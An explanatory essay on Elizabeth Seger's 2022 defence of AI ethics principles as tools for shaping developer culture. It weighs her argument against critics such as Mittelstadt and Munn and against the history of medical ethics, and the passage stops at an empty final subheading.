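# Elizabeth Seger's defence of principlism in AI ethics and governance

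## Why do critics say that AI ethics principles are empty?

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of values, such as "AI should be fair", that companies, governments and other bodies publish to guide the people who build and use artificial intelligence. They are called high-level principles because they name a value but leave open what to do in a given case. Relying on them as a tool of governance is called principlism, a term borrowed from medical ethics, where it refers to a more exact method of reasoning. In 2022 the researcher Elizabeth Seger defended principlism in a short commentary in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, arguing that principles shape the professional culture of AI developers. Principlism's many critics mainly complained that the principles are too vague to guide anyone, and many added that companies publish them mostly for publicity.

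### Agreement on the words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none from an individual African or South American country. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Six other principles were less common, ranging from beneficence (doing good) in 41 documents to solidarity in 6.

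These counts measure agreement on words, and there is much less agreement on what the words mean. Under "justice and fairness" the survey grouped calls for equality, diversity, consistency, freedom from bias, wider access and a right to challenge decisions. Those who wanted transparency differed over what to disclose: source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or the sums invested in AI. They also differed over how to achieve it, with data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposing audits and companies mainly proposing technical solutions.

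In May 2019 the 36 member countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, also adopted a set of AI principles, together with six other states. Three days later a state-backed Beijing institute published a similar set. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, compared five such sets and found the same five themes in them: the four classic principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and "explicability", which means roughly that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. They called the consensus fragile, since the wording varied and no law stopped a country or company from switching to a more convenient list.

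### How the four medical principles are meant to work

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American bioethicists, set out the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Non-maleficence forbids inflicting harm, beneficence requires preventing harm and doing good, and justice concerns who gets what. Respect for autonomy requires others to leave a person's choices free from control. According to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, it also requires them to disclose information, make sure that the person understands it and support the person's own decision. Each principle holds *prima facie*. According to *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, which deals with the assessment of health technologies, this means that one must fulfil the principle unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation.

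No fixed ranking settles such conflicts. Beauchamp and Childress instead offer two procedures, specifying and balancing, which *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) illustrates with Beauchamp and Childress's own examples. Specifying means narrowing an abstract principle until someone can act on it. For a patient who can no longer make decisions, "respect autonomy" can become "follow the instructions that the patient left while still competent". Balancing means reasoning about which norm should prevail when two conflict. For example, a doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether it could wait and whether a colleague could take the case. If the patient will probably die without her, she stays. Specifying is mostly for making policies, and balancing is mostly for deciding particular cases. Together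 they should bring principles, policies and judgements about cases into a coherent whole, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp recalled that people from medicine, law, theology and the social sciences could understand the principles with relative ease. He said the first aggressive challenges came in the mid-1980s. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made the sharpest one in a 1990 article, where they coined the word "principlism" to name what they saw as a fault in the approach.

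Clouser and Gert's argument, as Annoni (2026) reconstructs it in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, starts from what a principle does inside a moral theory. John Stuart Mill's principle of utility is shorthand for a worked-out account of right and wrong, and a person who is unsure how to apply it can go back to that account. Beauchamp and Childress took autonomy from Kant, good consequences from Mill and justice from John Rawls, but left out the theories. On this view, their principles are a set of chapter headings, or at best a checklist of things to think about. Clouser and Gert called them "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration", a line that *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025) brings into the debate about AI.

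Critics argue that specifying the principles does not solve the problem. Two people can specify and balance the same principles, follow the method correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, with no impartial standard to decide between them. On this view, the method is better suited to justifying a decision already made than to reaching one. Clouser and Gert, later joined by Charles Culver, also objected that the principles mix strict duties with worthy aims. "Respect for autonomy", for example, covers both the duty not to deceive patients, which a doctor can meet with every patient, and the aim of improving patients' ability to make decisions, which no doctor can pursue as far as possible for every patient.

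Beauchamp and Childress conceded that the principles offer little more than a classification scheme until somebody interprets and specifies them. But they denied that anyone in medicine starts from the bare scheme. Doctors bring to it their moral intuitions, the shared morality of their communities, the law and the rules of their profession, and their role gives them positive duties that strangers do not have. Annoni thinks, rightly it seems, that this explains where the principles get their content but not why anyone should accept that content as binding. For AI, though, the more awkward problem is that the reply presupposes a profession that already has such rules and roles.

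### What AI development lacks

Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

Mittelstadt began with common aims and fiduciary duties, which are duties to put another person's interests first. However much doctors disagree about health, they and their patients want broadly the same thing. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The developer, the company that buys a system and the person whom the system assesses may all want different things, and a private company owes its main fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Weighing one value against another then becomes a contest between interests. Hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also seek profits, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation protects their patients, whereas the law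 on AI, chiefly data protection law when he wrote, was patchy. Without fiduciary duties to protect them, users have to rely on a developer's conscience, a company's fear for its reputation or a public outcry.

He next said that AI development lacks a professional history and settled, shared norms of conduct. Doctors have argued for centuries about what makes a good doctor, and have revised their answer after their worst failures. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits. Software engineering, the closest field, has no well-defined standard of care, and the codes of ethics of its two big associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical. Such norms are also hard to develop. A doctor often sees how a decision affected the patient, but a developer may never learn how a choice of training data affected a stranger in another country. Large teams build the systems,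 nobody understands the whole, and people can rarely trace a fault to one person.

Third, AI lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice. In hospitals, high-level principles seldom figure openly in clinical decisions because ethics committees, accreditation, institutional policies and precedents have already translated them into practice. AI has some candidate methods, such as value-sensitive design, which brings the people affected by a technology and their values into the design process. But researchers had mostly tried these methods in universities, where there is less pressure to ship a product. The methods can ensure that people raise values during design, but they give little assurance that the finished system reflects them.

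The last was legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor faces malpractice suits and can lose the licence to practise. The ACM or the IEEE can expel a member, but that person can keep working because in most places the job requires no licence. Mittelstadt adds that codes of ethics seem to affect conduct only where organisations embed and enforce them.

The four conditions are not fully independent. A law that made developers answerable to the people their systems affect would supply much of the fourth and a good part of the first. Mittelstadt acknowledges this when he writes that one could count the principled approach a success if a regulatory framework with clear duties to users emerged from AI ethics. His case therefore depends on circumstances that can change, and he leaves open whether principles might help to change them.

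### Why "be fair" does not settle a design

Another part of Mittelstadt's argument would hold even if the laws were better. He argues that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the norms and technical requirements that people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. Suppose that every AI company agreed on transparency. One company then decides to publish its source code, and another decides to give each rejected loan applicant an explanation in plain language. Both can trace their rules back to the shared principle, but the agreement on transparency does not support either rule over the other, so each company has to defend its choice separately.

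Words like "fairness" and "dignity" make this worse because they name what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people hold incompatible views of what these words mean, and those views lead to different requirements. People may be able to agree on a word precisely because it doesn't specify which meaning is intended.

A hypothetical example shows how hard this dispute can be to settle. A test flags people for fraud investigation in two groups of 100. In the first group, 50 people have committed fraud, and in the second, 20 have. In both groups, the test catches 80% of those who committed fraud and wrongly flags 10% of those who did not.

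| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases that the test flags | 40 | 16 |
| Other people whom it wrongly flags | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| All flags | 45 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 67% |

An innocent person has the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, which seems fair. But flags are correct 89% of the time in the first group (40 of 45) and only 67% of the time in the second (16 of 24). It seems unfair that an investigator who treats all flags alike will be wrong about flagged people in the second group three times as often.

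Ordinary engineering improvements do not remove the conflict. Write *p* for the share of true cases in a group, *c* for the share of them that the test catches and *w* for the share of other people whom it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*). If *c* and *w* are the same for both groups but *p* is different, this share must also differ, unless the test never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a true case. Catching all 20 true cases in the second group would raise its share only to 71% (20 of 28). To reach 89% with the original 16 catches, the designers would have to cut the group's wrong flags from 8 to 2. An innocent person's risk of being flagged would then be 2.5% in the second group and 10% in the first, so the first group would have reason to complain.

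"Be fair" does rule out a test that works well on one group and badly on the other merely because nobody checked. But it doesn't determine whether the test should have equal error rates or equal reliability for the two groups. A decent answer would depend on what happens to people the test flags, how bad a missed case is and who bears the consequences, and the principle doesn't cover any of these.

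### What Mittelstadt recommends instead

None of this makes principles useless, and Mittelstadt does not claim that it does. He credits the initiatives with focusing public debate on a common set of issues and with making developers and the public more aware of them. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), a press release for the paper, he calls the trend towards principles welcome. What he denies is that they suffice, and his five recommendations are about what to add:

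1. Initiatives should define how their principles will have an effect over time, with binding accountability structures, reviews and independent audits.
2. Companies should open their development work to "bottom-up" ethics, in which researchers study real systems case by case and build up precedents.
3. Governments may need to license developers of high-risk AI, perhaps beginning with systems for the public sector such as facial recognition for the police.
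4. Attention should move from the ethics of individual professionals to that of organisations, including whether a given product or business model is legitimate at all.
5. Developers should treat ethics as a continuing process, in which some disagreements will remain, and stop looking for a technical fix.

Only the third depends on turning AI development into something like medicine. The second answers the justification problem most directly, since a profession uses precedents to record its choices between competing versions of fairness and the reasons for them.

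### Ethics washing

The charge of ethics washing goes further by questioning whether those who adopt principles mean well. Ethics washing is professing ethical principles to gain trust or delay regulation, without changing practice. Vague principles make this easier because breaches are harder to detect. An outsider may be able to catch a company breaking a promise to delete personal data after 30 days, but has much less to check if the company promises to respect human dignity. As Mittelstadt observes, a developer who signs a code without enforceable obligations gives up nothing and immediately gains in reputation, while policymakers get a reason not to legislate.

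Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote *From What to How*, has named some related habits. "Ethics shopping" means picking principles that justify what one already does, which is easy with at least 84 documents to choose from. "Ethics shirking" means doing less ethical work in places where one believes it will bring less return.

In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) agrees with other scholars that a company's misuse of ethics is no argument against ethics as such. But he thinks the ease of the misuse reveals a weakness in ethics done by drawing up lists of principles, particularly when companies put more effort into producing guidelines than into enforcing them. He points to the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American national commission on research with human subjects. Its members came from very different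 backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do in a specific case. They disagreed when they turned to general moral reasoning. In AI ethics the pattern is reversed, and people agree easily on principles but run into trouble as soon as they face a specific case.

The case against the principles does not depend on companies being insincere, which would be hard to prove from a published document. A company that sincerely wants to be fair still has to choose between the two versions of the fraud test.

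### Attempts to close the gap

Researchers have been trying since at least 2019 to close what they call the principles-to-practice gap, the difference between the principles an organisation states and what its staff and systems do. Morley and colleagues began by looking for tools that developers could already use. They reviewed 425 sources and sorted what they found by the five principles and by seven stages of development, from the first business case to monitoring after launch. The tools were heavily concentrated in statistical methods for explaining a system's outputs during testing. Few helped anyone judge a system's effect on individuals, and fewer still its effect on society. Most of the tools came with little guidance on how to use them.

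Even a tool that works could be misused. For example, a common kind of explanation tells people what would have changed the outcome of a decision. A lender that rejected a mortgage applicant because of her sex could truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning the real reason.

Five years later Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, argued that the rush to tools had skipped the work of interpreting the principles, because choosing a tool already involves deciding what a principle means. They proposed a method for defence organisations, using the British Ministry of Defence's AI principles as their example. An independent ethics board, with members from the military, civil society and technology suppliers, first maps a system's life from procurement to retirement and marks where ethical risks arise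 and who is accountable. It then interprets each principle by its purpose, much as a judge may read a constitution, and turns it into requirements. Under "justified and overridable uses", for instance, a system could pass from procurement to design only with an analysis of its ethical risks, an argument that its military value outweighs them and a procedure by which humans can override it. Lastly, the board decides how strictly each requirement applies. It might tolerate some opacity in a logistics system but almost none in a combat system.

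This method also relies on specifying and balancing principles, but it adds an institution, which is the valuable part. Clouser and Gert had complained that nothing impartial decides between rival specifications; here an independent board decides after the affected parties have debated them. But the requirements are the researchers' own examples, not the work of a real board, and Taddeo and colleagues admit that the exercise is futile if the organisation does not adopt the result. Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, worry instead that ready-made rules and hired ethics experts will reduce ethics to one more technical specification. They would rather build shared platforms where developers and others work out together what a principle requires in context.

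Critics have continued to make this complaint despite all these proposals. Taddeo and colleagues still reported it in 2024, from Luke Munn among others. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeat it for software teams, saying that principles conflict and practitioners struggle to apply them. They study coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software largely on their own. These agents regularly make small ethical choices, such as how long a program keeps users' data or whether a new screen works for blind people. Developers have begun to write high-level ethical principles into the configuration files that the agents read as instructions, but it is unknown whether the agents follow them. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to back these instructions with automatic checks where possible and to list the choices that an agent must refer to a person,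 though nobody has yet tested that advice with a software team.

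## What does Seger say that principles do?

Elizabeth Seger accepts most of this complaint. In the abstract of her 2022 commentary, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, she grants that the role of principles as a first step towards exact rules "quickly succumbs" to it. But she argues that their "primary value" lies in their influence on the culture of the people who build AI.

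Seger begins by asking why anyone states a principle like medicine's "do no harm", when it is either too obvious or too broad to help. Every doctor already knows not to hurt a patient on purpose, so the principle adds nothing in easy cases. In hard cases it is too broad to settle the question. For example, doctors who all accept it still disagree about whether helping a dying patient to end her life would break it.

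### A starting point for rules

Seger first says that a principle can start a discussion that ends in a rule, and she thinks few would dispute this. Doctors who have agreed to do no harm must then ask what this means for assisted suicide, abortion or a painful course of treatment. Principles also help researchers sort ethical problems into categories. Seger calls this the start-point function, and says that most writers on AI governance assume it is what principles are for.

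Turning a principle into a rule takes a lot of work. Somebody has to define the principle, find the situations where it matters and learn how the problem appears in practice. They then have to write guidelines for each situation and plan how to introduce and enforce them. People can disagree at every stage, and Seger thinks the prospect of controversy makes some reluctant to try. She accepts Mittelstadt's point that AI development lacks the shared goal and institutions that help medicine with this work. She also agrees that ethics washing is a serious danger, especially if companies only have to police themselves.

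### How a principle might change a profession

Seger calls her other answer the cultural influence function, which begins with a shared vocabulary. She cites a 2020 World Economic Forum white paper that said principles give AI developers common words for discussing design problems and risks.

She then argues that the words people use affect which problems they notice and which solutions they consider. In her example, developers of a medical diagnosis system who think mostly about optimisation and efficiency will approach it differently from developers who think about inclusivity and explainability. The second group might ask which patients are missing from the training data, or whether a doctor could follow the system's reasoning. Seger presents this effect as plausible and cites no study of it.

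Seger's strongest claim is that principles can help establish norms, which people follow because their colleagues expect it or because they would be ashamed not to. She says Beauchamp and Childress set out their four principles in response to clear abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. "Do no harm" was already central to medicine, but restating it as one of the four reinforced it as a defining feature of the profession. A doctor who ignored it would risk being ridiculed and rejected by other doctors.

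Respect for patients' autonomy was less obvious at first. Seger writes that before the modern principles, "doctor knows best" better described how doctors thought. She takes the change as a sign that introducing a new principle, however broad, can help to start a cultural shift. AI development has largely taken place within a Silicon Valley culture that values efficiency, optimisation and scale, and she hopes that fairness, accountability, explainability, inclusivity and transparency could challenge those values in the same way. But her medical examples don't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of the scandals, which can change a profession even without a list of principles.

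### Why culture matters to a regulator

Seger gives two reasons for caring about developers' culture. One is that no set of rules covers every decision. Medical staff treating an emergency outside hospital may have no time to consult detailed guidance and have to rely on general values instead. She expects that developers will need to do the same.

The other reason is that people comply better with rules they believe in. Drawing on Seth Baum's work on what motivates developers, she notes that checklists and impact statements create extra work, and that people who see no point in them may come to resent them and even the principles behind them.

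Seger compares two physicians who must both obtain a patient's informed consent before a procedure. One has internalised respect for autonomy, and she makes sure that her patient understands the options and has had every concern addressed. The other still believes that the doctor knows best, so he grudgingly does the minimum and cuts corners where he can. Both may end up with a signed form, and an inspector who checked only the forms would find no difference between them. The example works well for Seger because much of what the rule is meant to achieve depends on conduct that is hard to check.

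### The dual approach

Seger concludes that governments and others should back up explicit rules and regulations with principle-based initiatives to change the culture of AI research and development. In this dual approach, as she calls it, regulation is necessary to prevent ethics washing and secure minimum standards, and principles have a supporting role. She says that posting principles on the wall will not change a culture. Rules also help to change it, by reinforcing values and nudging norms. She also wants individual developers to take part in designing, explaining and enforcing the rules that will bind them.

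Her argument can be set out like this:

1. Principles are hard to turn into specific rules, and companies that answer only to their own principles can use them for ethics washing.
2. When members of a profession discuss principles regularly, they gain a common vocabulary that affects which problems they notice and which solutions they consider.
3. Principles can also help to establish norms, which members follow out of social pressure, pride or shame.
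4. Rules cannot cover every decision, and norms guide people where the rules are silent.
5. People follow a rule more fully when it matches norms they already hold.
6. So principles that move developers' norms towards the goals of policy will improve their conduct, both where there are rules and where there are none.
7. Norms alone do not guarantee minimum standards, so binding rules remain necessary.
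8. Therefore the most effective strategy combines binding rules with principle-based efforts to change culture.

The earlier steps don't fully support the last one. If those steps are true, principles are worth using alongside rules. But to show that the combination is the *most* effective strategy, Seger would have to compare principles with other ways of changing a culture, such as hiring different people, changing what managers reward or protecting whistleblowers, and she doesn't. The weaker conclusion is still enough to answer anyone who thinks principles are worthless.

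### Vague words and definite norms

Seger says the number of principles and their exact definitions do not much matter, as long as people engage with them consistently and debate them widely. Her view is far from principlism in medicine, where Beauchamp and Childress offered a method for reaching decisions. Seger's developer would approach a decision with the right concerns in mind but no procedure for settling them. She is defending principles as cultural tools, which is less than the title of her paper suggests.

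Seger's narrower defence avoids some of the critics' objections. Clouser and Gert complained that principles are at best checklists of issues worth remembering, but such a checklist is useful for Seger's purpose. The objection that vague words hide disagreement is harder for her to answer.

Vagueness does little to stop a principle from drawing attention to problems. The fraud test described earlier, for example, could not give two groups both an equal risk of wrong flags and equally reliable flags. A team thinking about fairness will at least compare the groups and so discover this problem, which a team that never thinks about fairness may miss.

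Norms need more definite content, because colleagues can only disapprove of a breach they recognise. If half the team thinks fairness means equal risk across groups and the other half thinks it means equal reliability, they can all criticise someone who never compared the groups. But they can't appeal to a shared norm against someone who chose the other definition. Mittelstadt writes that norms must be clearly defined and highly visible to influence practitioners.

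Seger's claim about compliance has the same problem. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that fairness means equal reliability, and a new law requires equal risk. She may resent that law more than a colleague with no view on fairness would, so her commitment to the principle would make the rule work worse. The problem is less acute for informed consent, because a doctor who respects autonomy can easily see why the rule exists.

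Seger could reply that she asks for debate, and that people who argue about fairness often enough will discover that they mean different things by it. That seems right, but Mittelstadt thinks people discover such differences only when they translate the principles and test them in practice. If he is right, the cultural influence function depends on some of the laborious work that made the start-point function so weak. Knowing the words is not enough, since software practitioners are generally familiar with ethical principles but still have trouble applying them, according to earlier research cited in *(No) Separation of Concerns*.

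### Does the culture have to come first?

Mittelstadt's second objection was that AI development has no shared professional history or settled norms. Seger in effect proposes using principles to create such norms. But principles may influence only people who already belong to a community that takes them seriously.

Mittelstadt's account of medicine gives Seger some support. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and stressed a paternalistic duty to benefit patients and limit harm. Respect for autonomy grew later. He writes that principlism arose to correct what its proponents saw as the unsatisfactory morality of the older Hippocratic tradition. It gave medicine a common moral language and became part of the training of students and practitioners. So even the leading critic agrees that principles influenced how a profession thinks. But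 medicine already had schools, codes and boards when principlism arose. Its history therefore suggests that principles can redirect an existing professional culture, but is much weaker evidence on whether they can create one.

Social pressure also depends on how much a person has to lose. A doctor rejected by other doctors has few places to go, while an AI developer whose team disapproves can often find another job. Still, people care what colleagues and fellow researchers think even when no licence is at stake. Mittelstadt took some hope from protests by Google staff, though he warned that people who put the public before their employer often suffer serious personal consequences. Seger's mechanism requires some kind of community, and AI developers have several. It probably doesn't require a profession as unified as medicine, though the resulting norms would be less uniform without one.

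*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests the opposite order. It points out that no professional body supervises developers and that the wider community has shown little interest in the concerns of AI ethics. The first step, it suggests, may be to formalise and regulate developers' work and make ethics a fundamental part of their training. Seger could accept most of this, since she expects rules and norms to change each other. Starting with regulation avoids having to wait for developers to be convinced, but on her account it also risks them doing only the minimum.

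Seger and Mittelstadt agree more than her paper suggests. She presents him as doubting that principles can play an important role in AI governance. But he accepts that codes of ethics can work where organisations embed and enforce them, and says legal accountability strengthens a profession's efforts to govern itself. Both reject governance by principles alone and want binding requirements.

Seger and Mittelstadt differ over whose behaviour they most want to change. Seger concentrates on developers and their values, while Mittelstadt wants attention to move to the organisations that employ them, because a developer who cares about fairness still has to meet a manager's launch date. Seger treats efficiency and scale as cultural values, which they are, but they are also how the companies make money, and a new vocabulary does not change that.

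Seger's strategy could also build the wrong kind of professional identity. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, warns that an identity built around the technical side of AI could detach developers from the fields where people use their systems, which have their own norms. Therapists, for example, keep what patients tell them confidential, but companies offering mental health chatbots have shared users' data for targeted marketing. Mussgnug argues that developers who see AI as a separate moral territory with its own principles may treat a therapist's duties as optional. Seger's approach could avoid this if a culture of responsibility included learning the norms of medicine before building a medical product, though developers can't learn those norms from general words like "beneficence".

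### Munn's case that culture shapes the principles

Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) makes a much harsher case against principles. Part of his argument reverses Seger's account of cause and effect, though he was not writing about her.

Munn calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He considers them meaningless because their key terms can cover incompatible aims. Under one declaration, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but information technology can help people communicate and trade while its carbon emissions harm other creatures. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as "sustainable". A company can therefore define its existing principles to suit products it has already planned, without needing to look for more convenient ones.

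Munn argues that AI principles are toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review whether its projects complied with its AI principles, but gave it no power to stop them. Munn adds that such principles seldom conflict with a company's business model.

Munn's charge of isolation bears most directly on Seger's argument. He describes an industry with a record of sexism and racism, citing a survey of more than 200 women with long experience in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. He also says that universities teach future developers little ethics. A code that deals only with a digital product sits "downstream" from company culture and does not address these deeper problems. Seger holds that principles help to form a culture, which then affects conduct, whereas Munn thinks the culture comes first and determines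 what happens to the principles.

Seger and Munn could both be partly right, since a culture can absorb a principle and be changed a little by it. Munn's examples establish that parts of the industry had a bad culture, but not that principles failed to improve it, which would take a comparison over time or between companies. His claim that AI developers work in an "a-ethical" space, where ethical dilemmas are never considered, even supports Seger. If that is the problem, it makes sense to give developers a vocabulary that brings such dilemmas to their attention.

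Munn also argues that work on principles is dangerous because it uses up money and expertise. He would rather see developers work with the groups that AI harms most and take on narrower tasks, such as documenting datasets, testing accuracy and auditing systems, backed by fines and lawsuits. He does not show that the money would otherwise go to these things. Like Seger, he wants businesses to have cultures open to critical questioning, which he expects their leaders to establish, but he doubts that principles will help.

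Lundgren replied to Munn in 2023, arguing that ethical guidelines for AI are in their "methodological adolescence" and that Munn had cherry-picked bad ones. He says people can write a good guideline even if they disagree about the concept of privacy. A guideline can build on existing data protection law, adopt the strictest reasonable interpretation, or require a company to choose a policy, enforce it and tell outsiders what it is. Lundgren relies heavily on one set of guidelines that turns seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance accuracy against explainability according to context, since accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability in policing. Lundgren argues that such a requirement is usable if a person can tell whether a developer has met it, even if it doesn't include a technical recipe.

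This is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but it concerns detailed guidelines. Lundgren defends the start-point function, the part of the case that Seger largely gives up. He agrees that guidelines have no force on their own and says that enforcement must come from elsewhere, such as law or standards that companies certify they have met.

Lundgren's answer on isolation is weaker. He points out that some guidelines require companies to establish a culture that promotes ethical behaviour and has little tolerance for unethical behaviour. But in the companies that worry Munn, the people who made the existing culture would have to carry out that requirement. Lundgren concedes that it is no "silver bullet". He adds that many guidelines already contain Munn's own proposals, such as audits and consultation. This is a fair point about the originality of those proposals, but Munn's complaint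 was that companies ignore what the guidelines contain.

### The response to Seger

Few later authors seem to have engaged substantively with Seger's argument. Silk (2022) contrasts her view with Mittelstadt's in *High Theory and Ethical AI*, an article for a general audience. Silk gives more weight than Seger does to principles' function as a starting point, but accurately reports her claims about vocabulary and norms. He doubts that the teams behind an AI rapper and an AI that won an art contest would share an understanding of "prevention of harm". He concludes that the first step is to get people from such different backgrounds to speak a common ethical language, which may require changing the profession itself. How the field is organised may therefore matter more than which principles it adopts.

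Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, cites Seger for the idea that principles can nurture a culture of responsibility among developers. He objects that principles will have little influence if they depend on the "whim and will" of AI companies. This objection only partly succeeds against Seger, because she also calls for regulation. His comparison with "bills of rights" for the internet is more troubling for her. Campaigners, companies and governments issued many of these, including a burst after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, but interest died down within a few years. Yilma thinks interest in AI principles will fade too unless an institution keeps the process going.

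There are signs that this has begun. Mussgnug reports that the publication of AI principles peaked around 2018 and that interest among scholars and regulators then fell sharply. Developers may still discuss the existing documents as much as before, even if fewer new ones appear. But Seger's argument depends on that discussion continuing, and she does not say who should make sure it does.

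## Do principles change how professionals think and act?

Medicine is Seger's main example of principles changing a professional culture. She thinks the four principles helped replace "doctor knows best" with respect for autonomy, but Beauchamp and Childress did not publish them until 1979. By then, American doctors had already changed their minds about whether to tell patients they had cancer.

### The order of events in medicine

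| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1947 | Judges at Nuremberg convict doctors who experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and set out a code that makes voluntary consent essential |
| 1957 | A California appeals court uses the term "informed consent" in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford* |
| 1961 | In a survey by Donald Oken, most doctors prefer not to tell patients that they have cancer |
| 1966 | Henry Beecher publishes 22 examples of unethical research |
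| 1972 | The press exposes the Tuskegee study, and a federal appeals court decides *Canterbury v. Spence* |
| 1974 | Congress passes a law on research with human subjects |
| 1977 | Most doctors in a repeat of Oken's survey prefer to tell |
| 1979 | The US government publishes the Belmont Report, and Beauchamp and Childress publish their book |

Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, took his examples from prominent institutions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017), he judged that the investigators had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent, or without any at all. Some had withheld effective drugs from patients with typhoid fever or from people at risk of rheumatic fever. Others had given people hepatitis or injected them with live cancer cells. Seger cites this article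 when she mentions the Tuskegee study, but Tuskegee is not among the 22 examples.

The public did not yet know about the Tuskegee study in 1966. In 1965, a Detroit doctor who had read a published report of the study wrote to the US Public Health Service, which ran it. Officials did not reply, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, filed an official protest in November 1966, five months after Beecher's article, but the study went on for six more years.

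Seger's error is small, but the correct order of events shows how much had happened before anyone wrote down the four principles. The historian David Rothman writes in *Strangers at the Bedside*, "Change began with a whistle-blower and a scandal." Beecher's article started the reform of research policy, according to *Henry Knowles Beecher, Jay Katz, and the Transformation of Research*, and the Tuskegee revelation then pushed Congress to legislate. The 1974 law created the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report, which based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp helped to draft that report while he and Childress were writing their book.

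All of this concerned research, but courts were separately challenging "doctor knows best" in ordinary treatment. *Salgo* required doctors to disclose the facts that a patient needs for an intelligent decision. *Canterbury* went further, requiring them to disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would think important, even if other doctors customarily did not mention it. A doctor who withheld such a risk could therefore lose a lawsuit seven years before the four principles appeared.

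Seger might answer that the principle of consent is much older than 1979, and that the Nuremberg judges stated it before any of these reforms. That is true, but the Nuremberg Code is a discouraging precedent. It was more specific than "respect autonomy", yet all of Beecher's examples came from the two decades after it. Governments had left scientists to enforce it. When Beecher first spoke publicly about the abuses, some colleagues accused him of breaking professional etiquette, so the profession's norms at the time worked against him.

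Still, Beecher needed a standard by which to judge the experiments wrong, and he used the principle of consent. Without a standard, his 22 cases might have looked like ordinary science, as they evidently had to the journals that published them. Principles may therefore help a scandal change a profession, even if they change little by themselves.

### Telling patients that they have cancer

The surveys on cancer are a rare measure of the shift that Seger describes. In Oken's 1961 survey, 90% of responding doctors preferred not to tell a patient the diagnosis. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 members of a university hospital's medical staff. Of the 264 who answered, 97% preferred to tell the patient.

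Doctors who favoured telling patients may have been more likely to reply. But even if every doctor who didn't reply had opposed it, more than a third of the staff would still have been in favour, compared with about a tenth of Oken's respondents. The two studies asked different doctors, and stated preferences don't show what doctors actually told patients, but a reversal this large is still hard to explain away.

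Novack and colleagues published their survey in March 1979 but did it in 1977, two years before Beauchamp and Childress's book came out, so the book cannot have caused the change that doctors reported. Later surveys of the same question could not show much effect either, because 97% leaves almost no room for a rise.

The doctors' own explanations are not much help, because in both surveys they mostly cited clinical experience, even though their policies were opposite. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction rather than research. The doctors surveyed in 1977 did put more emphasis on what they had learned in medical school and hospital training. This gives Seger some support, since professions pass on their norms through training, and Mittelstadt reports that the four principles later became part of medical training. The principles may well have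 helped to preserve the new attitude, but Seger claimed that introducing a principle can help to start such a shift.

*The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* notes that writers often date the start of medical paternalism's decline to around the end of the Second World War, and that its causes are "notoriously difficult to pin-point". Possible causes include the lawsuits and scandals, as well as better treatments, which made a cancer diagnosis easier to discuss.

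Japan offers a rough comparison. Doctors there did not begin telling cancer patients their diagnosis until the early 1990s, and the change was gradual. The four principles had been in print for more than a decade by then. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* attributes the change to growing understanding and adoption of informed consent, in both policy and practice. Many Japanese doctors still concealed the prognosis, especially when the disease was incurable, and American doctors also had trouble giving patients accurate information about it. A doctor can accept "respect for autonomy" and still find reasons not to tell patients how long they are likely to live.

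### Do people use the principles they endorse?

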